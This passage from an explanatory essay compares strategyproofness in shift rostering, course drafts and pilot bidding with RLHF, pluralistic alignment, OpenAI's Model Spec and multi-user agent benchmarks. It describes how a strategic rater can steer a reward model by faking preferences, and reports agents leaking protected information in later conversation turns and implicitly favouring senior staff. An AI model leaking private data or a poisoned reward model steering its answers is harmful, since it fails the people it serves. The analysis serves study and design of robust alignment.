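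If a company does want the highest average, the case for Nash learning depends on which answers people compared. If that mix of answers was very different from what the model writes, the guarantee could be worth these drawbacks. If the answers came from the model itself, Nash learning has much less to offer, because Oko and colleagues have shown that RLHF with capped rewards is also within a constant factor of the best possible distortion.

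## Can people gain by misstating what they want?

Scheduling software and reward models both work from what people report, which may differ from what they want. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else reports. In symbols, this must hold for every person i:

uᵢ(f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ))

Here f is the rule, Rᵢ is the person's true preferences, R′ᵢ is any other report she could make, and R₋ᵢ is everyone else's reports. The function uᵢ gives an outcome's true value to her.

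People can gain by exaggerating how much they want something if the scheduler chooses the roster with the highest total score. Suppose a free Saturday is worth 6 points to Ana and 9 to Ruth. Ana can get it by reporting 10. If Ruth also reports 10, the scores no longer show who wants the day more.

Asking for rankings instead of scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ana and another colleague, Ben, divide four days off (W, X, Y and Z) by a draft, in which they take turns picking. Ana picks first, Ben picks the next two, and Ana gets the last day. Ana prefers the days in the order X, Y, Z, W, and Ben prefers them in the order Y, W, Z, X. Each submits a ranked list, and at each turn the planner gives them the highest-ranked day still free.

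| Turn | Ana lists X, Y, Z, W (honest) | Ana lists Y, X, Z, W |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y |
| Ben | Y | W |
| Ben | W | Z |
| Ana | Z | X |

By moving Y to the top, Ana gets her two favourite days instead of her first and third. Ben ends up with W and Z instead of Y and W. Ana's trick works only because Ben ranks X last. If his list were Y, X, W, Z, he would take X while she was taking Y, and she would finish with Y and Z, which is worse for her than the X and Z she would get by being honest. So she needs to know or guess what Ben wants for the trick to work.

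*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) adapts the classical result that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person her favourite outcome from a menu that her own report can't change. If Ben hands in his original list, Ana can get X and Y, X and Z, or X and W, depending on what she hands in. Her favourite of these is X and Y, but her honest list gets her X and Z, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

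A serial dictatorship passes the test, so neither Ana nor Ben can do better by lying. If Ben chooses both his days first, he takes Y and W, and Ana's menu has only X and Z. If Ana chooses first, she takes X and Y.

### Why efficient rules turn into dictatorships

Making a rule strategyproof is easy if nothing else matters. If the planner always gives Ana X and Z without reading either list, nobody has a reason to lie. But this rule isn't Pareto efficient, because Ana and Ben might both want to swap if their preferences were different.

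Economists have proved that, when people each receive several items, essentially only dictatorships are both efficient and strategyproof. When students choose courses under a dictatorship, one of any two students chooses all her courses before the other chooses any (Budish and Cantillon 2010, *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*).

"Essentially" refers to some extra conditions that vary between the theorems. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) allows any preferences over sets of items and requires that no group can gain by lying together. The only efficient rules left are sequential dictatorships, in which the first person's choice may determine who goes second. *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems* (2015) attributes another theorem to Ehlers and Klaus. That theorem requires that a change in the available items affects everyone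 in the same direction, which leaves only serial dictatorships.

A small example helps show why sharing power gives people opportunities to lie. Suppose Ana starts with two free weekdays and Ben with a free Saturday. Ana values the Saturday at 10 and each weekday at 4, while Ben values the Saturday at 3 and each weekday at 5. The planner looks for an efficient trade that leaves neither of them worse off.

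| Trade | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 8 | 3 |
| One weekday for the Saturday | 14 | 5 |
| Both weekdays for the Saturday | 10 | 10 |

If the planner's rule picks the trade of both weekdays, Ana can claim that the Saturday is worth only 7 to her. Giving up two weekdays would then seem to leave her worse off, so the rule has to pick the trade of one. If the rule picks the trade of one weekday, Ben can claim that his Saturday is worth 6, and one weekday is no longer enough. Either way, somebody gains by lying. If each had started with a single day, there would have been only one possible swap and no terms to negotiate. A dictator has no terms to negotiate either, because she needs nobody's agreement.

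Lotteries don't easily stop people from gaining by misstating what they want. *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems* discusses the probabilistic serial rule, a well-known way to divide chances of getting each item. When items outnumber people, as shifts far outnumber nurses in a roster, this rule stops being strategyproof, and the share of cases in which somebody can gain by lying quickly approaches 100%.

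### Harvard's course draft

These theorems don't show how much gaming happens or how much harm it does. Budish and Cantillon could measure both at Harvard Business School, which assigns ten elective courses to each of about 900 second-year students every year. Students submit ranked lists, and a computer picks one course at a time for each of them. The order is random in the first round and reverses in every round after that, as in Ana and Ben's draft.

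A student games this draft by moving popular courses up her list, ahead of the ones that won't fill up. She doesn't need to know much to do this, and in May the school ran a compulsory trial and told students which courses were full and how many times over.

Before the trial, the school had also polled students on their five favourite courses, with no places at stake. The researchers treated the answers as honest and compared them with the lists that counted, which students submitted in July. Demand had changed significantly for 41 of 83 courses. It fell for 26 of the 47 courses that hadn't filled up in the trial and rose for none of them. It rose for five of the six courses that were at least three times oversubscribed.

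Gaming is a more likely explanation for the change than students learning from the trial that the popular courses were good. If they had learned this, the change should have lasted. But in a poll the following January, again with nothing at stake, demand differed significantly from the May poll for only 16% of courses, with no clear link to popularity. Real differences were harder to detect in January because only 163 students answered, compared with 460 in May, but the lack of a clear link to popularity still favors gaming.

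Budish and Cantillon then simulated the draft with honest lists and with the lists that students submitted, and compared both with a serial dictatorship in random order. Their working paper says 83% of students would have got their favourite course in an honest draft, 60% got it with the submitted lists, and 47% would get it under the dictatorship. The web appendix (2011) to the article published in 2012 has slightly different figures for its main analysis:

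| Rule | Got favourite course | Average rank of the ten courses | Got all ten favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft with honest lists | 82.2% | 7.66 | 1.5% |
| Draft with submitted lists | 63.3% | 7.99 | 2.2% |
| Serial dictatorship, random order | 49.0% | 8.74 | 29.7% |

A lower average rank is better, and 5.5 would mean that everyone got their ten favourites. The two sets of figures differ mainly because the appendix treats some changes between May and July as students changing their minds. When it counts all the doubtful cases as strategic mistakes, its figures are 82.7%, 59.7% and 47.3%, almost the same as the working paper's. How we interpret the changes therefore somewhat affects the estimated harm from gaming, but not the order of the three rules.

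Gaming does harm because it gives places in popular courses to students who would rather take something else. In the working paper, the two most popular courses were the true first choice of 50% of students but came first on 68% of the submitted lists. About a quarter of the places in them went to students who preferred another course. Nearly half of all students were clearly worse off than in an honest draft, and about 5% were clearly better off. For the rest, the effect depended on how strongly they felt about different courses, which rankings don't measure.

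The gaming also left students with courses they would happily have traded. Using the reconstructed honest preferences, the researchers found that students could have traded 15% of the places in ways that made everyone involved better off. Under stricter assumptions about which changes were gaming, the figure fell to 6%.

### Why the honest rule did worse

Under a serial dictatorship, nobody has a reason to lie, and no such trades exist because the result is always Pareto efficient. But fewer students get their favourite course, which Budish and Cantillon attribute to what they call callousness. A student with an early turn takes even her ninth and tenth choices before others have made their first, and she may take a course that somebody else wants most even though it hardly matters to her.

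Suppose two students with random, unrelated tastes divide four courses. If the first student picks two courses and the second gets the other two, the second student's favourite is still there half the time, so on average 75% of the students get their favourites. If they pick in the order first, second, second, first, only one course is gone when the second student starts. Her favourite is then still there three-quarters of the time, and the average rises to 87.5%.

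The gap grows with the number of courses. For S students who each take m courses, again with random tastes, honest lists and one place per course, the share who get their favourite is:

- 1 − (S − 1) ÷ (2S) under a serial dictatorship
- 1 − (S − 1) ÷ (2Sm) under the draft

With 900 students and ten courses each, these come to about 50% and 95%. Real tastes overlap much more, so the gap at Harvard was smaller. Callousness is also a problem for people who don't mind risk, since a student in the example who cared only about her average chance of getting her favourite course would still choose the draft.

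Harvard's figures are for a random order, which gives everybody the same chance of going first. A seniority order is harsher, because the same people choose last every month.

### Rules in between

The published article proposes a draft in which software picks strategically on students' behalf. Students submit honest lists, and the software works out when each course will fill up. It then finds the latest turn at which a student can still get her favourite course and saves that turn for it. It does the same for her second favourite with the turns that remain, and so on. In the first example, X will still have places at Ana's last turn, so the software would use her first turn for Y, and Ana would have no reason to change her list.

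On the Harvard data, about 60% of students would get a better average rank from this proxy draft than from the existing one, and 39% would get a worse one. Overall, its results fall between those of the honest draft and the draft with submitted lists. The proxy draft makes gaming equally easy for everyone, including students who are bad at it, but it can't remove all the crowding.

Students do best by listing their true preferences in the proxy draft, as long as no single student can noticeably change when courses fill up. That is a reasonable assumption for 900 students but a poor one for a ward of 16 nurses, where one nurse's list can determine which Saturdays are left.

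Other designs give up a little of each ideal. Kornbluth and Kushnir (2024), in *Undergraduate Course Allocation*, propose a market-style method that is approximately efficient, envy-free and strategyproof. They compared it with a widely used method, using preferences estimated from a university's data. Under their method, about 500 fewer students (8%) envied somebody with the same or lower priority.

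*Paired Course and Dorm Allocation* (2025) keeps serial dictatorships but links two of them. Students who care relatively more about their dorm room choose earlier for rooms and later for courses, and students who care relatively more about courses do the reverse. If students differ only in whether rooms or courses matter more to them, every student does better on average than with separate random orders for rooms and courses. A ward could try something similar by letting each nurse choose early for either Christmas or the summer holidays.

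Points cause a further difficulty when they are used for two purposes. At the University of Michigan's business school, students bid points for courses. The school used the bids to decide who had the strongest claim to each place, and also to judge which courses each student preferred. Suppose a student can take two courses and has 100 points. She wants course X most but expects a low bid to be enough, so she bids 10 on it and 45 each on Y and Z. All three bids are high enough to get her a place, but the school gives her Y and Z because she bid more on them.

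Sonmez and Unver (2010) point out that such a bid can be the best one to make with the information she has. They recommend asking for a ranking as well as the bids. The same advice would suit a ward where nurses bid points for shifts.

### Why pilots train to bid

Airline software that serves pilots strictly by seniority is a serial dictatorship, so a pilot should have nothing to gain by misstating her wishes. Her bid doesn't affect the schedules of more senior pilots, and junior pilots' bids can't take anything away from her. Her choices are limited because every flight needs a crew, but those limits are the same whatever she bids.

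Yet pilots put effort into bidding well. *Pilot Schedulers Compare PBS Notes* (Perkinson, 2026) describes a two-day workshop held in May 2026 by the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, for 64 volunteers from 21 of its pilot groups. They discussed how to layer preferences strategically and how to recognise bids that are impractical or contradict each other. The union has training videos on the bidding software that most of its members use, and United's newest system gives pilots feedback on their bids based on their seniority. Weigel, in *Getting the Most Out of Your Airline's Preferential Bidding System*, says creative bidding can make a pilot's life much better, though new pilots may not notice much difference until they gain seniority.

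The likely reason is that pilots can't express everything they want in a bid. Suppose a pilot values a whole free weekend at 10 points, a single free day at only 1, and a Lisbon trip at 4. If the software adds up points for separate days, the closest she can get is to bid 5 for Saturday and 5 for Sunday. The software may then give her only Saturday off instead of the Lisbon trip. If she knows that senior pilots will take every free Sunday, she should leave the weekend out of her bid. She gains by predicting what others will leave, without trying to deceive anyone.

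This would also explain why gains grow with seniority. A pilot near the bottom of the list has few schedules to choose from, so describing her wishes well makes little difference. Perkinson adds that pilots who bid skilfully can sometimes get things normally beyond their seniority. In a strict seniority system, this can happen only when more senior pilots leave something good behind, perhaps because they bid badly or want something else.

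Some bidding errors hurt the pilot who makes them. Captain Doug Marchese of JetBlue told the workshop that schedules can quickly become unmanageable when the software grants preferences that conflict. He was concerned about fatigue because the software doesn't always take workload into account.

People can gain by misstating what they want in systems that maximise total satisfaction, as some European airlines' software was designed to do. Suppose each pilot has 100 points, and Ana honestly gives 60 to a Paris trip and 40 to a Rome trip. Nobody else wants Paris, but Ben gives Rome 50, so Ana gets only Paris. If she moves 30 points from Paris to Rome, she gets both. Assigning trips by seniority prevents this, but it is callous towards junior pilots.

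### What is known about hospital wards

In the hospital and care studies described here, the closest thing to direct evidence that people misstate their requests comes from Toronto's care homes, where nurses at first gave most shifts the top score of 3. If they did this because they feared losing work, they were misreporting out of caution and gained nothing by it.

A nurse who understood the tool could get a shift she prefers by falsely claiming to be unavailable for another. Suppose Ana and Ruth will each work one of two shifts. Ana scores Monday at 3 and Tuesday at 2, and Ruth scores them at 3 and 1. If both are honest, Ruth gets Monday, because that gives a total score of 5 instead of 4. But the tool fills as many shifts as it can before it considers preferences. If Ana marks Tuesday as 0, meaning unavailable, the only way to fill both shifts is to give her Monday. She risks ending up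 with no shift at all if a third nurse has a stronger claim to Monday. The Toronto results contain no evidence that anyone tried this.

Staff can also put pressure on managers outside the request system. Some nurse managers interviewed for *Nurse rostering* thought they had to grant requests because staff would otherwise call in sick. One said to give staff their requests "or they will not turn up anyway". If that is right, a nurse whose honest request fails can still get the day off by falsely calling in sick, and a strategyproof rule for making the roster wouldn't stop her. But this is what managers believe about their staff, and some of the absences they have in mind may be due to real illness.

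Favouritism, or the appearance of it, could encourage exaggeration too. Holton and colleagues heard from nurses and midwives who were frustrated because they thought the same staff always got their requests. Someone who believes that honest requests fail has less reason to keep making them. But one manager in *Nurse rostering* valued self-rostering because everybody could see what others had asked for and received. That could discourage exaggeration, since colleagues would notice if a nurse claimed every month that she couldn't work weekends, and she would have to explain why.

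Nurses sometimes game management systems, though not always for their own benefit. *Gaming the system to care for patients* describes home-care nurses in Norway who got around their managers' time targets to look after patients properly. Their colleagues and nurse-leaders seemed to accept this. The study isn't about rosters, but it suggests that staff on a ward might tolerate a false shift request if they think the cause is good.

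A misleading report may also be honest. At Harvard, the researchers checked 1,744 listings of popular courses against what a student playing well would have done, and 97 didn't match. About 60% of these were courses that students had dropped from their lists, probably because they had changed their minds. About a third were small misjudgments, as when some students moved a course down because the trial suggested it was safe, and then didn't get it. On a ward, a nurse's request can be wrong because her partner's shifts changed after she sent it. Penalties for lying would also punish her, while an easy way to correct a request would help her and do little for a liar.

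### When raters want to steer a model

Language models trained with RLHF also depend on honest reports. Standard RLHF ranks answers by Borda score, and raters can gain by lying under this rule. In the earlier example with five raters, three ranked the answers a, b, c and two ranked them b, c, a. Answer b won with a Borda score of 0.7, against 0.6 for a. If two of the three raters who like a best pretend to prefer c to b, by picking c whenever they compare the two, the score of b falls to 0.5 and a wins.

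*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how their judgments count. It suggests using rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that choose the answer that beats every other by a majority, whenever one exists. Such a rule would have chosen answer *a* from the start in this example, but these rules can be manipulated in other cases.

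*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care how the final model behaves. Each rater compares a fixed set of answers and may judge them as if she had different preferences. The company keeps each rater's judgments separate, uses them to estimate how much she values each feature of an answer, and looks for the model with the highest average value across raters.

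In the worst case, a single strategic rater can provably make the result almost as bad as possible. She does it by pretending to care about something that no rater cares about. Suppose nine of ten raters prefer answer B to answer A by 1 point, and the tenth prefers A by 1 point. On average, B leads by 0.8. Answer A contains ten bullet points and B contains none, but no rater cares about bullet points. If the tenth rater judges every comparison as though each bullet point were worth 1 point to her, she adds 10 points to A in her own scores and 1 point to A's average. A now leads by 0.2, and the model gives her the answer she wants.

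This lie would be easy to tell. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who values each bullet at 1 point chooses the answer with one more bullet about 73% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. With 1,000 raters, though, she would have to make each bullet seem worth almost 100 points, and no realistic number of comparisons could convey that. The worst-case proof assumes as many comparisons as the lie requires, so it describes a small panel of experts much better than a large pool of raters.

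### The price of honest raters

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no fully strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average value, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

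Following a single rater can lead to a large loss because it ignores how much the others value the alternatives. Suppose each of ten raters has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, and all ten value a compromise answer at 0.99. If a model picks one rater's favourite over the compromise, she gains 0.01 and the other nine lose 0.99 each. The average value falls from 0.99 to 0.1, even if the model chooses the rater at random.

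Restricting the kinds of choice a model faces gives better results. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers, and assume the company already knows how each person's preferences depend on the features of an answer. The company can then hold a separate vote on each question. Nobody gains by voting for the answer she likes less, and exaggeration has no effect because only which answer she prefers counts. For the same reason, 51 people who barely care can, on every question, outvote 49 who care a great deal.

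Kleine Buening and colleagues' own remedy replaces the average with a median. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate from each rater's judgments how much she values each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' values.
3. Judge each possible model by the lowest score it could have within the margins of error, and choose the model for which this is highest.

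Suppose five raters value brevity at −2, 0, 1, 3 and 4. The average is 1.2 and the median is 1. If the rater at 3 reports 100 to get shorter answers, the average rises to 20.6, but the median stays at 1. She can move the median only by reporting a value below 1, which would make answers longer. In the example with bullet points, nine of the ten raters have a value of 0, so the median is 0 whatever the tenth reports.

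The method isn't perfectly strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the median and let a rater gain a little by lying. The most she can gain shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of comparisons she makes, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. This holds only if her comparisons cover the whole range of ways the model might behave, because a lie could push the model in any direction and the company needs to know what she thinks of the result.

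The guarantee also requires that a model can set every feature independently, for instance by combining any level of detail with any length. In practice, more detail usually means a longer answer, so a rater who likes detail but dislikes length even more could gain by pretending to dislike detail.

Using the median limits the influence of liars by ignoring extreme values, but it also ignores honest people who have a lot at stake. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the resulting model approaches the best average as the company adds raters and comparisons, but this result relies on the median being close to the average. Suppose one user in ten values a mention of financial aid at 10 and the others value it at 0. The average is 1, but the median is 0.

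It also needs a lot of data. Part of the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of raters and shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons each one makes. If a company doubles its raters, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep this part of the guarantee the same. The bound may be too pessimistic, but it is a reason to avoid the usual practice of pooling judgments without recording who made them.

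### A nurse's reasons to lie, and a rater's

A nurse who misstates her wishes can get a Saturday off within weeks. She is one of perhaps 16 people, knows her colleagues' habits, and sees the result of every attempt, so she can learn what works. But she also has to keep working with the people who lose out. If she invented a wedding, they may find out and refuse to swap shifts with her next time.

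A paid rater has much less to gain from steering a model. Her judgments are a tiny share of the data, and the model they help train may appear months later and she may never use it. Unlike Harvard's students, who saw in a trial run which courses to move up their lists, she normally can't see how her choices changed the result. But she is anonymous to the people affected, so nothing like a colleague's refusal deters her.

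A rater's pay probably matters more to her than the model does. If she earns a fixed amount per comparison, she gains by working fast. If the company rewards agreement with other raters, she gains by guessing what they will say, even when she disagrees. A method that guards only against attempts to steer the model wouldn't remove either incentive, because neither involves steering. Some researchers have designed payments that make honest answers worthwhile. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications.

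Careless or uncertain answers can change the results even when nobody is being strategic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many judgments don't represent a stable preference. In its experiments on existing datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right. People may be inconsistent because a question is hard or new to them, and leaving them out could silence a group with a different view.

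The incentives change when raters are also users. Someone who relies on a chatbot for work, or wants it to favour a political cause or product, has a personal interest in how it answers and can organise with others who agree. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check unvetted users' judgments. The company shows a user answers from two models, one of which it knows to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This should catch people who click at random, but it would be less likely to catch a user who judges other subjects honestly and lies only about the one she wants to influence.

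## Which lessons from rosters hold for AI systems that serve many people?

Standard RLHF turns raters' disagreements into one score for each answer. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to reflect several legitimate points of view instead of one averaged view. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it in 2024. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

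- **Overton pluralism** means showing the range of reasonable views. The model sets out the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions, and for leaving things as they are. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that public debate treats as acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism** means adapting to a chosen view. If a user wants to put access for people with limited mobility first, the answer follows that priority throughout.
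- **Distributional pluralism** means matching the spread of views in a population. If 50% of people favour broad expansion, 30% exemptions and 20% no change, the model gives those answers in the same proportions.

Each form has a rough equivalent on a ward. A planner who lays out several Pareto efficient rosters shows a range of options, and a nurse's preference scores steer her own shifts. The planner could match the spread of views by drawing one nurse's name at random and adopting her favourite roster. That rule is strategyproof, but it can miss a compromise that everyone ranks second.

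All three forms leave open whose views count. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, ask who decides which views are reasonable enough to show, and whether a model should match the opinions of the whole world, a local community, experts or historically marginalised groups. Copying the current spread of opinion can copy the inequalities that shaped it. They regard these questions as policy choices that statistics alone can't settle.

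A good match for a whole population can also hide large errors for groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size choosing between two options. Option A is chosen by 80% of one group and 20% of the other, or 50% overall. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still predicts 50% overall, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Of the 29 studies that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria, four dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of those tested whether a model covered the views of a particular country or subgroup.

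### Separate answers and taking turns

A steerable model can give each user her own kind of answer, just as a roster gives Ana and Ruth their own shifts. In one way this is easier than making a roster, because answers aren't scarce. If everyone can choose from the same settings, nobody has a reason to envy another user's setting, since she could switch to it. So envy-freeness, which is often impossible on a ward, is easy to achieve here.

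This works only if the model follows every setting equally well. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may respond to a demographic label with a stereotype instead of the preferences people in that group have reported. The model might then represent some users' outlooks accurately but distort others. A company could check for this by comparing how well the model serves each group, much as a ward counts free weekends.

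Separate answers don't help when only one decision is possible. Each resident can read a different argument about car-free streets, but the city still has to choose one plan. If officials ask an AI agent to draft that plan, they need a rule for combining preferences as much as the ward does, because steering only determines which official's priorities the draft follows.

A ward can also give people separate shares over time by having them take turns. This works because the same people keep facing similar choices, so Ruth can get next month what Ana got this month. A family that asks an assistant to pick a film every Friday also faces a repeated choice, and the assistant could keep track of how often each person's choice has won.

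Taking turns makes little sense for a model's answers, because most users don't know one another and someone may ask about a custody dispute only once in her life. If she gets a bad answer, a better one for a stranger next week won't make up for it. Taking turns makes even less sense for safety limits. Suppose a tenth of raters want a model to help with malware, and the company lets it do so one week in ten. Refusing during the other nine weeks wouldn't undo the damage.

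### Who sets the limits?

A model's safety limits resemble a roster's hard constraints, because they are meant to hold however much a user wants an exception. OpenAI publishes its limits in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a major revision on 29 October 2026. The revision has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

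The Spec also has a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. The rules have different levels of authority. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) describes three of these levels in a comparison of the old and new versions. The roster equivalents in the table are approximate.

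| Level | What can override it | Roster equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | No instruction from a developer or user | A legal minimum rest period |
| User-level principle | An explicit instruction from the user | A rule against isolated working days that a nurse may waive |
| Guideline | The context, even without an instruction | A soft constraint with a small weight |

In the October revision, OpenAI moved a rule about controlling and communicating the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level. In roster terms, it turned a hard constraint into one that somebody can waive. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports that it may change little in practice, given what users could already do. The comparison with a nurse who waives a rule is imperfect, because side effects can fall on people other than the user.

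The chain of command works like Air Canada's seniority list. Developers choose from what OpenAI leaves them, and users choose from what developers leave them. Users can't override a rule from higher up, however strongly they feel. People who don't use the model have no place in the chain. They depend on the limits and on the Spec's value of care, which includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected.

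It is harder to say why the company should be at the top. Many of the Dutch ward's rules came from national law and a collective labour agreement, so voters and workers' representatives had some influence over them. OpenAI writes its own rules and has its own interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A limit adopted for that reason may still be good, but a user who runs into it can't easily tell whom it protects.

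There is a case for letting the company decide, since it can respond to a new danger within days and has to answer for its product in court. A majority of users might also vote to remove a limit that protects outsiders. But the company has a similar temptation, since it can profit from pleasing users at other people's expense. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing the rules helps people understand them, but people outside the company would need some power to change a root-level rule in order to shape them, like the power a union has when it negotiates rest periods.

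### Written weights and trained weights

A solver can't return a roster that breaks a hard constraint, but training a model only makes forbidden answers less likely. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports that OpenAI doesn't think its current models fully reflect the revised Spec and is exploring new training methods to help them do so.

The Spec also has no numerical weights for its values. Researchers at the Taiwanese hospital could change one weight and see how many more shift preferences went unmet. Nobody can make a similar change to the Spec to see how much freedom users would lose if the model took less risk of harm. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases.

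A model's actual trade-offs depend heavily on its training, including which answers raters compared and how the formula combined their choices. Testers can estimate these trade-offs by giving the model many difficult cases. But to change a trade-off and see who gains or loses, the company usually has to train the model again.

Written weights don't make a system open unless people can see them. If Ruth's union had the ward's weights, it could rerun last month's roster with different ones. The nearest equivalent for a model would be a record of whose judgments shaped it. Ratto and colleagues suggest showing users which populations and datasets contributed to an answer. A company can't do this fully if it never recorded who judged which pair of answers.

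Even a written document contains choices that are easy to miss. The October revision dropped much of the detailed style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects to what OpenAI counted as style. Loving humanity and being curious had each had its own section, and he thinks they deserved a higher place rather than a lower one. As with the Dutch nurse's late shifts, the category a wish was put in determined how much it would count before anyone weighed it against other wishes.

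### Negotiation and appeal

Ana can ask the planner for a reason, complain to her union or try to settle the conflict with Ruth. Healthcare workers tended to consider this last option fairer than leaving the conflict to software. A user of an AI model has fewer options. She can steer its answers or switch to another company's model, but she can't negotiate the limits. A shop owner whose competitor uses a model to write false reviews of her shop can't steer that model, and she may never learn that one was involved.

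AI can help a small number of people negotiate. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. In one group, a language model then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and in confidence, and proposed a revised deal that replaced the original only if both accepted it. The other group kept their original deals. People in the first group were more satisfied with their final agreement, by 0.74 points on a 7-point scale (95% interval 0.38 to 1.11), and rated it fairer.

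The veto stops the model from imposing a deal that either side thinks is worse. A similar go-between could help Ana and Ruth discover that each would rather have the other's weekday off, without revealing their reasons to each other, but it couldn't create a second free Saturday. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the interview itself, because people often like being asked what they want and the group that kept its original deals wasn't interviewed.

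Mutual consent works for two people, but not for the millions a model affects. Somebody would veto almost any change to a default, so the default would stay however bad it was.

### Agents that serve a group

AI agents that serve several named people at once are the closest match to scheduling, because they can ask each person what she wants and propose compromises. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe such an agent's task with almost the same formula as a ward's integer program:

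maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, using only permitted actions

Each U measures how well an action serves one user, and each w is the priority that someone outside the model gives her. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models with invented users on three tasks:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive may want to halt work on a new model while an engineer wants to continue it. The agent must choose the valid instructions, based on authority and the company's overall goal, and carry them out.
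- **Private information.** The agent guards something like a salary database. It must answer authorised users but refuse others, some of whom lie about their authority.
- **Meetings.** The agent must find a time that suits everyone who has to attend. Some participants reveal when they are free only if it asks.

The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the stronger models. A model's score in the first column falls when it accepts invalid instructions or rejects valid ones.

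| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Serving authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

Meetings were the hardest task, and the models' main difficulty seems to have been keeping track of several people rather than finding a free hour. Yang and colleagues gave four models the same meetings again, with the same constraints, but had one organiser answer for everybody from their calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. For instance, GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when all the availability was known from the start.

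The exact percentages depend on the simulated participants. When a weaker model played them, success rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points. Newer agents may also do better, as OpenAI's models improved on this task from 53.5% with GPT-5.1 to 68.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agent that decided a roster by need would have to keep people's reasons private, but an agent that protects private information in one answer may still reveal it in a later one. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to the information.

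A model can also favour senior people without being told to. In one version of the first task, Yang and colleagues usually gave the most authority to an intern or another junior employee, and explained that authority depended on who owned the task, not on job titles. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for carrying out instructions fell from 70.3 to 63.6, which suggests it had partly relied on titles. If a ward rotated who chose shifts first, a model with this habit could still favour senior staff without anyone noticing.

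The benchmark fixes the weights in advance, so it tests whether agents follow a rule for combining people's wishes, not whether the rule is fair. Yang and colleagues say that their order of authority isn't a recommendation, and that users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions.

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing fairness. It tested nine models on planning 650 group trips in China, with an average of 4.2 simulated travellers whose preferences counted. Each traveller had hidden preferences at four levels: must, prefer, avoid and reject. Travellers mentioned one to three of these preferences at the start, then spoke only if the agent addressed them or a plan went against a strong preference. About 77% of the trips involved a conflict. The agent could ask someone to compromise or split the group for part of the trip.

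A plan gained or lost 2 points for each strong preference it satisfied or violated, and 1 point for each weaker one. It lost 1 point in total for splitting the group in two, so an afternoon apart counted the same as violating one traveller's weaker preference. As with a roster, somebody had to choose that weight, and some families would disagree with it.

| Model | Preferences discovered | Average points per traveller | Fairness | Workable plans |
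|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 10.47 | 54.2 | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 9.66 | 52.1 | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 8.63 | 44.9 | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 7.21 | 48.1 | 1% |

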